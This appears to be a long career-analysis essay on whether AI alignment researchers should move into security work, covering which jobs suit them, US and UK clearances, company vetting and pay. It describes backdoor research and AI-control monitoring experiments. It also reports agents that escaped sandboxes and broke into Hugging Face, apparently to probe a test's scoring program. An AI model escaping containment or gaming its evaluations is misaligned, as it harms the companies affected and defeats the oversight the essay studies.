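Counter-intelligence staff also have to recognise a spy's approach before any secret has leaked. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer now at the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters that she helps executives spot threats that look like chance encounters at gyms or coffee shops. People learn this by handling many cases, most of which turn out to be harmless.

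Alignment researchers can still help such a team without joining it. For the insider-risk post, Anthropic prefers candidates with specialised knowledge of risks in the AI sector. An investigator with a police background may not know whether a copied file holds a trivial script or a highly valuable training method, but a researcher could quickly tell them.

### Jobs where knowledge of models counts

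Alignment researchers have already done some of the experiments relevant to securing the model itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors and then applied standard safety training, which often failed to remove them. Someone who has run an experiment like this knows how to test for a backdoor, and knows that a clean result is weak evidence that the model has none. 80,000 Hours lists detecting backdoors and cleaning training data among the research that security needs.

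Part of defending against data poisoning is still conventional security. An attacker has to get the bad data into the training set, perhaps through an employee's account or a supplier, and an engineer has to stop that by controlling who can change which files. A researcher who treats poisoning purely as a statistics problem may build an excellent filter but leave the stored data open to tampering.

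Companies don't always look for knowledge of models when hiring for work that concerns models. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's jobs in preventing misuse by customers do not involve coding. The company wants expertise in fields such as biology and explosives, and people who can think like an attacker.

Alignment researchers' skills fit agent containment best. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research, is a good example of their work. The researchers had a powerful model write programs and assumed it might try to hide a flaw in them. A weaker model that they trusted checked the programs for anything suspicious, and people reviewed a small share of them. The researchers then tested these safeguards by playing the part of the untrustworthy model as well as they could.

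Anyone who can design that experiment can help design a company's monitoring. In the experiment, however, tasks are held until the monitor has checked them. At a frontier company, agents may take thousands of actions while the monitor checks one, and somebody has to decide whether to halt an expensive job because of an alarm that is probably false. The sealed environment in which the agents run also depends on operating systems and networks, which many alignment researchers know only as users.

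Security professionals know how to contain a system, and alignment researchers have thought more about what a contained AI might try to do. That is why 80,000 Hours can say that security professionals have "exactly the right skills" for this work while also recommending a technique within AI control as a subject for beginners. It warns that AI safety leaders sometimes don't realise that their ideas overlap with existing security work. For instance, in the 1970s computer scientists set out the principle of giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and the security field has fifty years of experience with how organisations fail to follow it.

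Frontier companies have begun to create jobs that combine security and alignment work. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for an *Abuse Investigator (AI Self Improvement Risk)*. "Abuse investigator" is a standard job title, but alignment researchers were discussing AI self-improvement long before security departments took an interest in it.

In standards and policy, how well an alignment researcher fits a job depends largely on whether it involves writing rules or checking compliance with them. Anthropic's *Audit, Security GRC* (2026) advertises a compliance job (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance). The person hired helps run quarterly audits against several sets of requirements, including SOC 2, which business customers often demand, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The listing names one certificate, the CISSP, which ISC2 awards only to people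 with about five years of paid security work, so a researcher cannot get it just by passing the exam.

Alignment researchers are better suited to writing rules, particularly where none exist yet. Someone who has tested monitors for misaligned models could propose the measures still missing from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, and an auditor could help word them so that outsiders can check compliance.

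### Why machine-learning skill is not security skill

A machine-learning researcher normally chooses the model, the data and the measure of success, then tries to improve an average. Raising accuracy from 97% to 99% is good progress by that standard. A defender can't choose the test, and attackers look for the 1% of cases that still fail. If they can't find a weakness in the model, they try the company's other systems, such as its payroll software.

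Even researchers who specialise in attacking models can lose sight of this. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues, compares academic work on such attacks with what happens in practice. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which here are calculations of how to alter an input to push a model towards the wrong answer. The paper draws on three industry case studies and concludes that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. It argues that this is also why companies had not prioritised defences against the academic attacks.

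Companies had other reasons for neglecting them. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and those at 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. This could partly explain why Apruzzese and colleagues describe so few reports of sophisticated attacks, since a company can't report an attack it doesn't detect.

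Later studies have narrowed the disagreement. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six of the most studied types of attack could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed attackers knew more about the target than real ones would. Microsoft's red team reached a similar view by attacking AI products. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues, reports that an attacker can break an AI system without computing gradients.

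These findings may not fully apply to frontier companies, because most of the evidence comes from ordinary businesses facing ordinary attackers. Frontier companies' worst adversaries are states, which can hire machine-learning specialists, and anyone who steals a model's weights has all the information that academics often assume an attacker has. The findings therefore don't rule out the possibility that someone will use advanced mathematics to attack a frontier model.

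Machine-learning skill also helps in testing whether a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. They adapted their attacks to each one and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had usually reported attack success rates near zero. A security department without that skill might have bought and trusted one of those defences.

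But in the public cases so far, intruders have taken information from AI companies other than the models themselves. Huxiu recounts that in early 2023 a hacker got into a discussion forum for OpenAI's employees and stole details of the company's technology, but didn't reach the systems that held its models. The defence against that is better control over who can log in and what they can read. An alignment researcher joining a security team should expect to spend a lot of time on this kind of work, and employers should ask whether the candidate would find it interesting.

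### Do alignment researchers share the security mindset?

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, gave the best-known account of the security mindset in a 2008 essay of that name. His example was a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the manufacturer posted the ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone would post ants, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anybody whose address he wrote on the card.

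Schneier argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people can't help noticing how to make them fail. He suspected that this mindset was much harder to teach than technical subjects such as cryptography. If he is right, alignment researchers who already think this way have the rarer skill, and the technical knowledge they lack is easier to acquire. 80,000 Hours draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It agrees that the mindset takes time and practice to develop, but thinks that most AI specialists haven't developed it and that the problems are too urgent to wait until they do.

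Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, thought that AI designers needed the security mindset too. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he wrote that an ordinarily paranoid designer imagines an attack, adds a defence against it and goes on to the next. Someone with the deeper mindset looks for a design that stays safe even against attacks nobody has imagined.

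Yudkowsky used passwords as one illustration. An ordinarily paranoid engineer encrypts the file of users' passwords. A better one asks why the computer has to keep the passwords at all, and stores only a scrambled form that is enough to check a login. Yudkowsky wanted people to approach advanced AI the same way, because a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find the one route its designers overlooked, as a burglar might.

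Many alignment researchers learned this argument early, and they apply it literally in agent containment. Others reject it, including Quintin Pope, who argued in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning, partly because designers do not normally face an intelligent enemy when they train a model. Alignment researchers disagree about whether to use the security mindset, so employers cannot assume that a candidate has it and have to assess each one.

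A researcher who is good at imagining how systems fail may still lack skills that security professionals learn on the job. Imagining a failure has no deadline and no immediate consequences. Someone defending a system under attack has incomplete logs, a chief executive on the phone, and a choice between shutting down a service that customers depend on and leaving an intruder inside for another hour. The defender has to work out which of the many possible failures matters that night, and then go back to dull maintenance for six months without getting careless.

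The AI companies' own record suggests that foreseeing an escape is not enough to prevent one. People in AI safety have worried for decades about AI systems escaping containment, and many people who foresaw the danger work at these companies. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into another company from a test environment in 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has pointed to incidents at Anthropic in which agents escaped sealed environments to cheat on tasks, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. It isn't public who designed each of those environments, and security engineers may have helped.

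Employers could test for the mindset directly by giving a candidate the plan of a real system, such as the gateway through which researchers query protected weights, and asking how to get around it. A good alignment researcher will probably produce a long list of ways. The interviewer learns more by then asking which three weaknesses to fix this month with two engineers, and what to do if an attacker exploits one of the others first.

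### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not meant to release. Investigators therefore had to find out both what had happened on the computers and why the agents had done it.

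The first was a job for incident responders. OpenAI had to contain the agents, reconstruct their activity, work out why its safeguards had failed and prevent a recurrence. It brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, a security company that investigates break-ins, to check the main findings and suggest changes to its technology and procedures. Hugging Face, like any victim of a break-in, had to establish what the intruder reached, replace passwords and keys that may have leaked, and tell the people affected. None of this work requires a theory of what the intruder wanted, and most of it is too urgent to wait for one.

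OpenAI turned to alignment researchers for the second problem. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their results. Greenblatt was lead author on the control experiment described earlier, so he had spent years thinking about models that work against the people supervising them.

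The three found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a shared board, though OpenAI had thought they were isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. A skilled log analyst could have produced those numbers, but working out the motive required more familiarity with AI agents. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

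The distinction affects what a company should do next. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, the company can secure the answers better. If training has taught them to investigate whatever decides their score, they may look for the scorer in the next test too, and the company has to change how it trains or grades them. Incident responders could have closed every security hole the agents used without fixing that cause.

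Such an investigation is also most prone to error when judging motive. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour, and researchers who expect scheming may be too quick to find it. Here the researchers concluded that the motive was less sinister than theft, which is mildly reassuring about their judgement. A stronger check would be for a second group to examine the same records without knowing the first group's conclusion.

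The investigation also had limited independence, because OpenAI requested it and set its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period the researchers could examine as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a start date of 26 June. The researchers did not audit OpenAI's security as a whole. They do state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

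All three kept their jobs, spent about a week at the company and contributed what they already knew, while others handled the forensics. A researcher considering a switch therefore has a third option besides staying put and retraining as a security professional.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to routinely log cases of agent misbehaviour and have the most serious ones investigated for the motives behind them, ideally by independent researchers. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

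The work would be valuable but would employ few people. Three investigators on site for six days would work at most 18 days in total. At that rate, 36 incidents a year would take about 650 working days, or roughly three full-time jobs. Even if analysis and writing tripled that figure, nine or ten people could do all the work.

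## Security clearances and company vetting

An alignment researcher with the right skills may still need a security clearance or company vetting to work in security. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. In the United States, getting one usually takes months, and non-citizens are almost always ineligible. Vetting is an employer's own checks, which are faster and which non-citizens can pass. Most security jobs inside frontier companies require only vetting, because model weights are commercial secrets rather than classified information.

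### How a US clearance works

Individuals can't apply for a clearance on their own. An employer has to sponsor them for a particular job, and a private company can do that only if the government has found the company itself eligible. US federal regulations require the company to have a legitimate US or foreign government need for access to classified information, so a startup without classified work usually can't sponsor anyone.

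*What DCSA Actually Does*, a post by Jones on the blog of a job board for cleared workers, explains that the employer decides that a job requires access to classified information, and the government decides whether the person may have it. Companies must request clearances for only as many employees as they need, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. A frontier company therefore can't put its whole alignment team through the process in case a few members later move into classified work.

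The candidate then fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, drug use, debts and trouble with the police. The government is replacing the old form, the SF-86, with a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. In early 2026 investigators sent back 3.4% of applications, for reasons such as missing fingerprints, and each returned application took 12.5 days on average to sort out.

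The next step is the investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. Its investigators check official records and, for Top Secret cases, also interview the candidate and people who know them.

An adjudicator then weighs the findings and decides. If the government intends to refuse a contractor's employee, it sends a statement of its reasons, which the employee can contest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a successful candidate must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know" for each piece of information. Access to the most sensitive intelligence requires further approval and sometimes a polygraph (lie-detector) test.

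The checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Automated searches for problems such as arrests have largely replaced reinvestigation every few years. Jones reports that they produce about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per 100 people each quarter. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new classified project even while they keep working on their current one.

These continuous checks also give the best available measure of the cleared workforce. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reports that DCSA had enrolled about 984,000 contractor staff, roughly a quarter of everyone in its programme, which implies a total of about 3.9 million. Some of these contractors have since left their jobs, and most of the others have jobs that involve little computer security. But if one in a hundred had relevant skills, employers could choose from nearly 10,000 people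 who have already been vetted.

### Citizenship and the background check

The citizenship rule excludes many alignment researchers before anyone reviews their record. An older Defense Department rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for access to classified information*, reserves clearances for US citizens unless there are compelling reasons for an exception, such as special expertise. Non-citizens who qualify, including permanent residents, may get a Limited Access Authorization, which covers only specified information and is not a full clearance. Expertise in AI agents might justify an exception, but an employer would be unwise to count on one.

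Adjudicators judge citizens against 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since 2017. They still consider the whole record, as in an earlier version in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998), which describes the process as examining "a sufficient period of a person's life". Few answers on the form lead to automatic refusal. The guidelines on foreign ties, drug use and handling protected information are probably the most likely to cause trouble for alignment researchers.

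Alignment research is international, so a candidate may have a foreign partner, co-authors abroad and a grant from an overseas foundation. Clearance adjudicators mainly consider whether a foreign government could use a relationship to put pressure on the candidate. A brother in China will normally attract more attention than a co-author in Canada. Dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American, though hiding it might.

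The drug guideline follows federal law, so recreational cannabis can count against someone who used it legally under California law. Agencies cannot clear anyone who currently uses controlled drugs unlawfully. For past use, adjudicators consider how recent and frequent it was. Lying about drug use on the form is a separate problem, and often more serious than the use itself.

Protected information includes an employer's trade secrets as well as government documents. A researcher who kept unpublished code after leaving a company, or passed internal papers to a journalist, may have to explain why. Criticising an employer in public is not in itself a breach. A researcher who dislikes secrecy on principle may not want cleared work.

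William Henderson, a retired investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, lists foreign involvement and substance abuse among the causes of long clearance delays. In his example, one applicant gets a clearance in 90 days and another waits 300.

Britain also requires a sponsor, but has different levels. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard is a check of identity, employment history, right to work and unspent criminal convictions, and is not a formal clearance. The levels above it are the Counter-Terrorist Check; the Security Check (SC), which allows regular access to secret material; and Developed Vetting (DV), which allows frequent access to top secret material. Foreign nationals can sometimes get an SC if they have lived in Britain long enough for officials to check their history, though some posts may be open only to British citizens.

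### How many researchers are foreign nationals

Nobody appears to have published a count of alignment researchers by nationality. The nearest figures come from the *Global AI Talent Tracker* by MacroPolo, a think tank. It covers researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Among the top researchers working at US institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

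The country where a researcher earned their first degree is only a rough guide to their citizenship. Some researchers who studied in China have since become US citizens, and some who studied in the United States were foreign students. Alignment researchers may also differ from the rest of the field, since many work in London and would need a US employer as well as US citizenship to get a US clearance.

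If ten alignment researchers had the same educational backgrounds as MacroPolo's sample, three or four would have American undergraduate degrees. More than four might be US citizens, but a funder's plan would probably fail if it required all ten to get clearances.

Nationality can also matter in work that requires no clearance. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, as Fortune (2026) reported. If a similar order covered a company's own staff, a foreign researcher could lose access to the model they were hired to protect. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Employers should check these rules before designing a job for a foreign researcher.

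### How long a clearance takes

The government publishes several averages for Top Secret cases, and they cover different parts of the process.

| Average | What it measures | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|
| 57 days | Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | All DCSA cases, January to March 2026 |
| 205 days | Start to finish, fastest 90% of cases | Cases across the government, October to December 2025 |
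| 227 days | Start to finish, fastest 90% of cases | Contractors, October to December 2025 |
| 243 days | Start to finish, all cases | Contractors, latest figures |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives the lowest figure. The council, which oversees vetting reform across the government, calls these the fastest investigations in more than a decade. The Secret-level average was even lower, at 44 days. But an alignment researcher joining a company should plan around the contractor figure of 243 days. ClearanceJobs breaks this down into 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate it and 126 to decide it. A contractor's Secret clearance took 197 days.

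The 57-day and 243-day figures differ by 186 days. Starting and deciding the case, which the 57-day figure leaves out, account for 146 of those days. The other 40 come from the longer average investigation, probably because the contractor figure includes the slowest tenth of cases and covers a different group of people. Henderson notes that the council's averages include a very large number of military recruits.

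The 227-day figure for contractors' waits in late 2025, from an earlier ClearanceJobs report, left out the slowest tenth of cases. The government now averages all cases, which raises the figure even if nobody waits any longer, so the 16-day increase since then doesn't show that contractors' waits have grown.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that 86% of the older timing figures it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. GAO analysed only 42 figures, by Jones's count in *DCSA Processing Times*, from seven agencies in one quarter of fiscal 2024. It does not claim that the same error rate holds across the government.

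Most of the errors came from one faulty calculation method, which affected the reported times for 95% of clearances across the government. Much of the data published from 2020 to 2024 therefore made the process look faster than it was. Agencies told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so the averages in the table should not contain that error. But in 2026 GAO was still warning that the intelligence director's office, which oversees clearances, had not dealt with the unreliable data.

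New applicants may face longer waits. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, DCSA's queue of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third fiscal quarter (April to June). Investigations for higher-risk cases, including Top Secret, still took only about 60 days that quarter, but the council treats the length of the queue as an early sign of future delays.

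Some people can start sooner because the government can give a contractor's employee temporary eligibility while the investigation continues, provided nothing worrying has turned up. This eligibility normally lasts no more than a year, excludes non-citizens and does not cover everything a final clearance would. The government can withdraw it, and the employee cannot appeal. Jones found no published average for how long it takes to get, so the wait is hard to plan for.

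Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much faster than hiring someone who needs one. Within the Defense Department, officials take about two days to approve the transfer of a clearance to a new organisation at the same or a lower clearance level. That gives frontier companies a reason, besides experience, to recruit former intelligence officers for classified work.

### Which security jobs need a clearance

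OpenAI has a separate industrial security team for its classified work with government customers, and some of that team's jobs are closed to anyone without a clearance. OpenAI's advert for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* requires applicants to already have Top Secret eligibility, access to sensitive intelligence and a current counter-intelligence polygraph. An alignment researcher would need to have got all three through an earlier job.

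The same team advertises for a *Personnel Security Specialist* at OpenAI to process colleagues' clearances and keep the records the government requires. OpenAI evidently expects to have enough cleared employees to need a specialist for the paperwork. But the team exists to support classified government programmes, and an engineer could do most of the work of protecting model weights from theft without joining a classified programme.

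Other jobs are open to people who could get a clearance later. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to have "an active US security clearance, or willingness and eligibility to obtain one", according to a copy of the advert that a government jobs site posted in May 2026. Dagens PS described the requirement the same way in December. In the advert, the line appears under "You might thrive in this role if you have", which reads more like a preference than a strict condition.

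OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* advert has nearly the same wording but specifies a Top Secret clearance. For an American alignment researcher, the bigger obstacle to either job is the experience required, which is at least ten years for the detection lead. For a foreign researcher, there is also the problem that being willing to get a clearance doesn't make them eligible for one. It would be worth asking the recruiter whether the company requires the clearance or only prefers it.

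Most of the remaining work involves only the company's own secrets. Testing a model for backdoors, designing monitors for AI agents, reviewing cloud permissions and preparing for a commercial audit don't normally require classified information. Someone on these teams might need a clearance to receive a classified warning about a foreign hacking group, but the company can have one or two people cleared for that and let them pass on whatever the government permits.

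This could change at the highest security levels. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to have custodians cleared by the company itself. But if the government did the vetting under its existing clearance rules, a company could be unable to use many of its foreign engineers in the jobs where it has the fewest people to spare.

### How companies vet and monitor their staff

A company first has to establish that applicants are who they claim to be. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says it expects people "seeking employment under false identities" to keep targeting it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*. Anthropic also warns that foreign states and competitors may pressure genuine employees. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warnings don't show how often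 either happens.

Employers can check identity documents, qualifications, previous jobs and, within limits, criminal records. OpenAI promises in its job adverts to consider qualified applicants with criminal records, as California's fair-chance laws require, but says it may withdraw an offer if the record bears on duties such as protecting confidential information.

Government investigators can vet people much more thoroughly than companies can. For example, they can search intelligence files, and some agencies require polygraphs, which federal law prohibits most private employers from using. US law also generally stops a company from preferring citizens to permanent residents or refugees, even if it is worried about spying, unless another law or a government contract requires it.

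For that reason, companies also limit what people can reach once they are inside. Constantin, drawing on a Financial Times report, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of OpenAI's offices. Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

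Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It gave no details, which is sensible if the aim is to catch spies, but it means outsiders can't judge how well the measures work.

The recording-device case at OpenAI illustrates why a check before hiring is not enough. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, the accused engineer, a Saudi national, also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

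If the allegations are true, a background check might have found nothing, because the suspicious behaviour came after he was hired. Monitoring might have picked up the searches if somebody knew he had no reason to make them. The tool could instead have blocked his access to the documents, and investigators would not have had to guess his motives.

Alignment researchers moving into security can expect more of this scrutiny than they are used to. The team that runs the monitoring has access to especially sensitive information, so somebody has to monitor its members too.

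### A timeline for a citizen and a non-citizen

Suppose two alignment researchers, one a US citizen and the other in the United States on a work visa, decide to move into security and already have the skills for the jobs they want. Assume that each needs 90 days to find a job, 30 days to leave the old employer and pass company vetting, and 30 days in the new post to become useful, and that the non-citizen needs another 30 days for the new employer to prepare and file visa paperwork.

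| | Post that needs no clearance | Post that needs a Top Secret clearance, which the employer sponsors after making an offer |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | 90 + 30 + 30 = 150 days, or about five months | 90 + 243 + 30 = 363 days, or about a year |
| Non-citizen with a US work visa | 90 + 60 + 30 = 180 days, or about six months | No realistic date without citizenship or a rare exception |

For the cleared post, the citizen's notice period and company vetting both fit within the 243-day wait for clearance. Temporary eligibility could shorten the wait, while a polygraph or complicated foreign ties could lengthen it. A company might employ the researcher on unclassified work from the fifth month and move them to classified work when the clearance arrives, in which case the delay does little harm. If the job is entirely classified, the researcher would do better to keep their old job until the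 government decides.

The non-citizen's prospects depend on immigration status. A new permanent resident normally has to wait five years to naturalise, or three if married to a citizen, and then needs a sponsor, as every applicant does. With the year shown in the table added, they could start useful work in a cleared post after about six years, or about four if married to a citizen. Someone on a temporary visa must first obtain permanent residence, which can take more than a decade for applicants born in India.

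A researcher living abroad might need many months to get a visa, even for a job that requires no clearance, so a frontier company with an office in their own country could be a better choice. OpenAI, for instance, has advertised in London for a *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*.

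## What each group is paid and what a move costs

Most security staff and alignment researchers at frontier companies earn base salaries of about $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Nonprofits and governments pay both groups much less, so how a move affects someone's income depends more on the employer than on the field. Training a switcher for a year can cost an employer far more than the difference in pay.

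### Advertised pay

Base salary is the fixed cash part of pay. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer equity, meaning shares in the company, but don't publish its value in their job adverts. Base salaries therefore understate the pay gap between these companies and a government or charity, which has no shares to give.

OpenAI's senior investigator job has the widest pay range, probably because it covers several cities. A listing of the same job for San Francisco alone started at $383,000, so a candidate there shouldn't expect an opening offer as low as $230,400. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is a more technical job that involves writing and tuning the rules that flag suspicious behaviour by staff. It requires at least five years' experience and has a lower maximum salary.

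Anthropic pays its threat-intelligence engineer $75,000 to $100,000 more than its insider-risk investigator, perhaps partly because the engineer has to write production-quality code. Finding listening devices pays about as well as threat intelligence, at roughly $320,000 to $405,000 a year. Dagens PS reports that pay as a monthly figure in Swedish kronor, converted here at the article's exchange rate.

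An alignment researcher with a software background might qualify for one of these jobs, Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*. Anthropic lists three years of software engineering "and/or" five years in detection, incident response or threat hunting, and calls security experience only a plus for the software engineers. But it also wants people who have handled security incidents and know the usual monitoring tools, so someone who has only run experiments would still be a weak candidate.

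Some AI companies pay security staff less. The jobs site that copied OpenAI's investigator advert also listed a senior security analyst job at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paying $140,000 to $180,000.

The best pay figures from a safety organisation come from Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for signs that they scheme against their developers. *AI Security Researcher* describes a job breaking into Apollo's own systems and fixing the weaknesses found. Apollo offers equity and sells a product that monitors coding agents, so its pay is only a rough guide to what a charity would offer. In March 2026 Apollo was also looking for its first full-time security employee, with at least seven years' experience.

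The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre advertised the same pay for a researcher on the security of AI agents (NIST, *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*) as for a hacking expert (NIST, *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist*, 2026). NIST recruited for a cyber post there under a special hiring power because of "a severe shortage of candidates". By 30 September, however, at least two of the centre's teams were not hiring (NIST, 2026).

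Britain uses an allowance to pay technical staff more than its civil-service pay scales permit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* gives a single pay range for its cyber team, and Tech Nation's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* breaks the same range down by level. The top level pays £145,000, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 allowance. The AI Security Institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which is nearly £20,000 a year at that level. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, includes no comparable allowance in its advertised range for a two-year security post.

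Lloyds Banking Group's *AI Security Engineering Lead* (2026) and *AI Security Specialist* (2026) offer a useful London comparison for ordinary industry. Both jobs involve AI, so the bank's other security jobs may pay less.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists its pay for alignment roles, and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) lists the pay in Britain. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a jobs site, listed a post at Apollo, a safety organisation, for someone to build systems that monitor AI agents. Fellowships are hard to compare with these jobs because they usually pay a stipend for a few months, and fellows then have to find work.

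| Type of post | Employer and job | Advertised base pay per year | Equity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, AI company | OpenAI, senior investigator | $230,400–500,000 | Yes | Feb 2026 |
| | OpenAI, insider-threat engineer | $266,000–385,000 | Yes | Sept 2026 |
| | OpenAI, threat investigator | $230,000–385,000 | Yes | Sept 2026 |
| | Anthropic, insider-risk investigator | $245,000–305,000 | Yes | Apr 2026 |
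| | Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer | $320,000–405,000 | Yes | June 2026 |
| | Anthropic, detection and response engineer | $300,000–405,000 | Yes | Jan 2026 |
| | Anthropic, data-centre security engineer | $405,000–485,000 | Yes | Dec 2025 |
| Security, safety organisation | Apollo Research, AI security researcher, San Francisco | $214,000–280,000 | Yes | 2026 |
| | Apollo Research, the same job in London | £144,000–189,000 | Yes | 2026 |
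| | Apollo Research, senior security engineer, London | £130,000–200,000 | Yes | Mar 2026 |
| Government or public institute | NIST, cyber and agent-security specialists | $121,785–197,200 | No | Feb 2026 |
| | UK AI Security Institute, cyber team | £65,000–145,000, including allowance | No | July 2026 |
| | The Alan Turing Institute, security post | £70,179–85,000 | No | June 2026 |
| Security, ordinary industry | Lloyds Banking Group, AI security lead, London | £107,304–130,000 | Not stated | Aug 2026 |
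| | Lloyds Banking Group, AI security specialist, London | £84,051–95,000 | Not stated | Aug 2026 |
| Alignment, AI company | Anthropic, alignment researcher, San Francisco | $350,000–500,000 | Yes | July 2026 |
| | Anthropic, alignment researcher, London | £250,000–270,000 | Yes | Feb 2026 |
| Alignment, safety organisation | Apollo Research, agent-monitoring researcher, London or San Francisco | £100,000–200,000 | Yes | May 2026 |

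Most of the pay figures for security jobs at frontier companies come from the companies' own job adverts. The figures for OpenAI's investigator job, for Apollo and for Anthropic's alignment jobs come from copies of adverts on other sites, though Dagens PS found the same pay range for the investigator job on OpenAI's site.

The figures for security executives are much higher. Kathy Lavinder, who runs a recruitment firm, told Reuters that top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards. The headhunter Austin Cowan told The Indian Express in May 2026 that packages of $7 million or $8 million were becoming more common.

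The two estimates may be compatible, because Lavinder was describing annual pay and the article does not say what period Cowan's packages cover. An $8 million package paid over four years, a common period for stock awards, would be $2 million a year. Either way, few alignment researchers could expect such an offer, because the companies are paying for experience running large security departments.

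### Who gains and who loses by moving

At the midpoint of each salary range, a security researcher who left Apollo's San Francisco office for Anthropic's threat-intelligence job would go from $247,000 to $362,500, before equity. The reverse move would cut base salary by nearly a third. The Anthropic engineer would lose at least $122,800 a year by joining NIST, even on the highest salary NIST advertised.

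Safety organisations can compete much better with ordinary employers. In London, Apollo's minimum salary for a security researcher is £14,000 more than the maximum Lloyds offers for its AI security lead, though the bank may pay a bonus. The UK AI Security Institute's two highest levels pay £125,000 to £145,000, which also compares well with the bank. A safety organisation that can't outbid OpenAI could therefore try to recruit experienced defenders from banks by offering them a raise.

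Many alignment researchers at nonprofits could earn more by moving to a frontier company, without learning any security. Anthropic's lowest advertised alignment salary in London is £50,000 above the top of Apollo's range for its monitoring researcher. So if someone doubles their income by moving from a nonprofit to a frontier company's security team, the raise may not reflect their new security skills, since the company might have paid them even more to continue doing alignment.

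An alignment researcher already at Anthropic would usually take a pay cut by switching to security. The insider-risk job pays at least $45,000 less than the alignment job. The pay range for detection and response overlaps with the alignment range, but its midpoint is $72,500 lower. Data-centre security pays slightly more than alignment, but Anthropic wants ten years' experience of protecting storage devices. Anyone considering an internal move could ask whether they can keep their current salary, particularly if both jobs involve building monitors for AI agents.

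### Do alignment researchers come cheaper?

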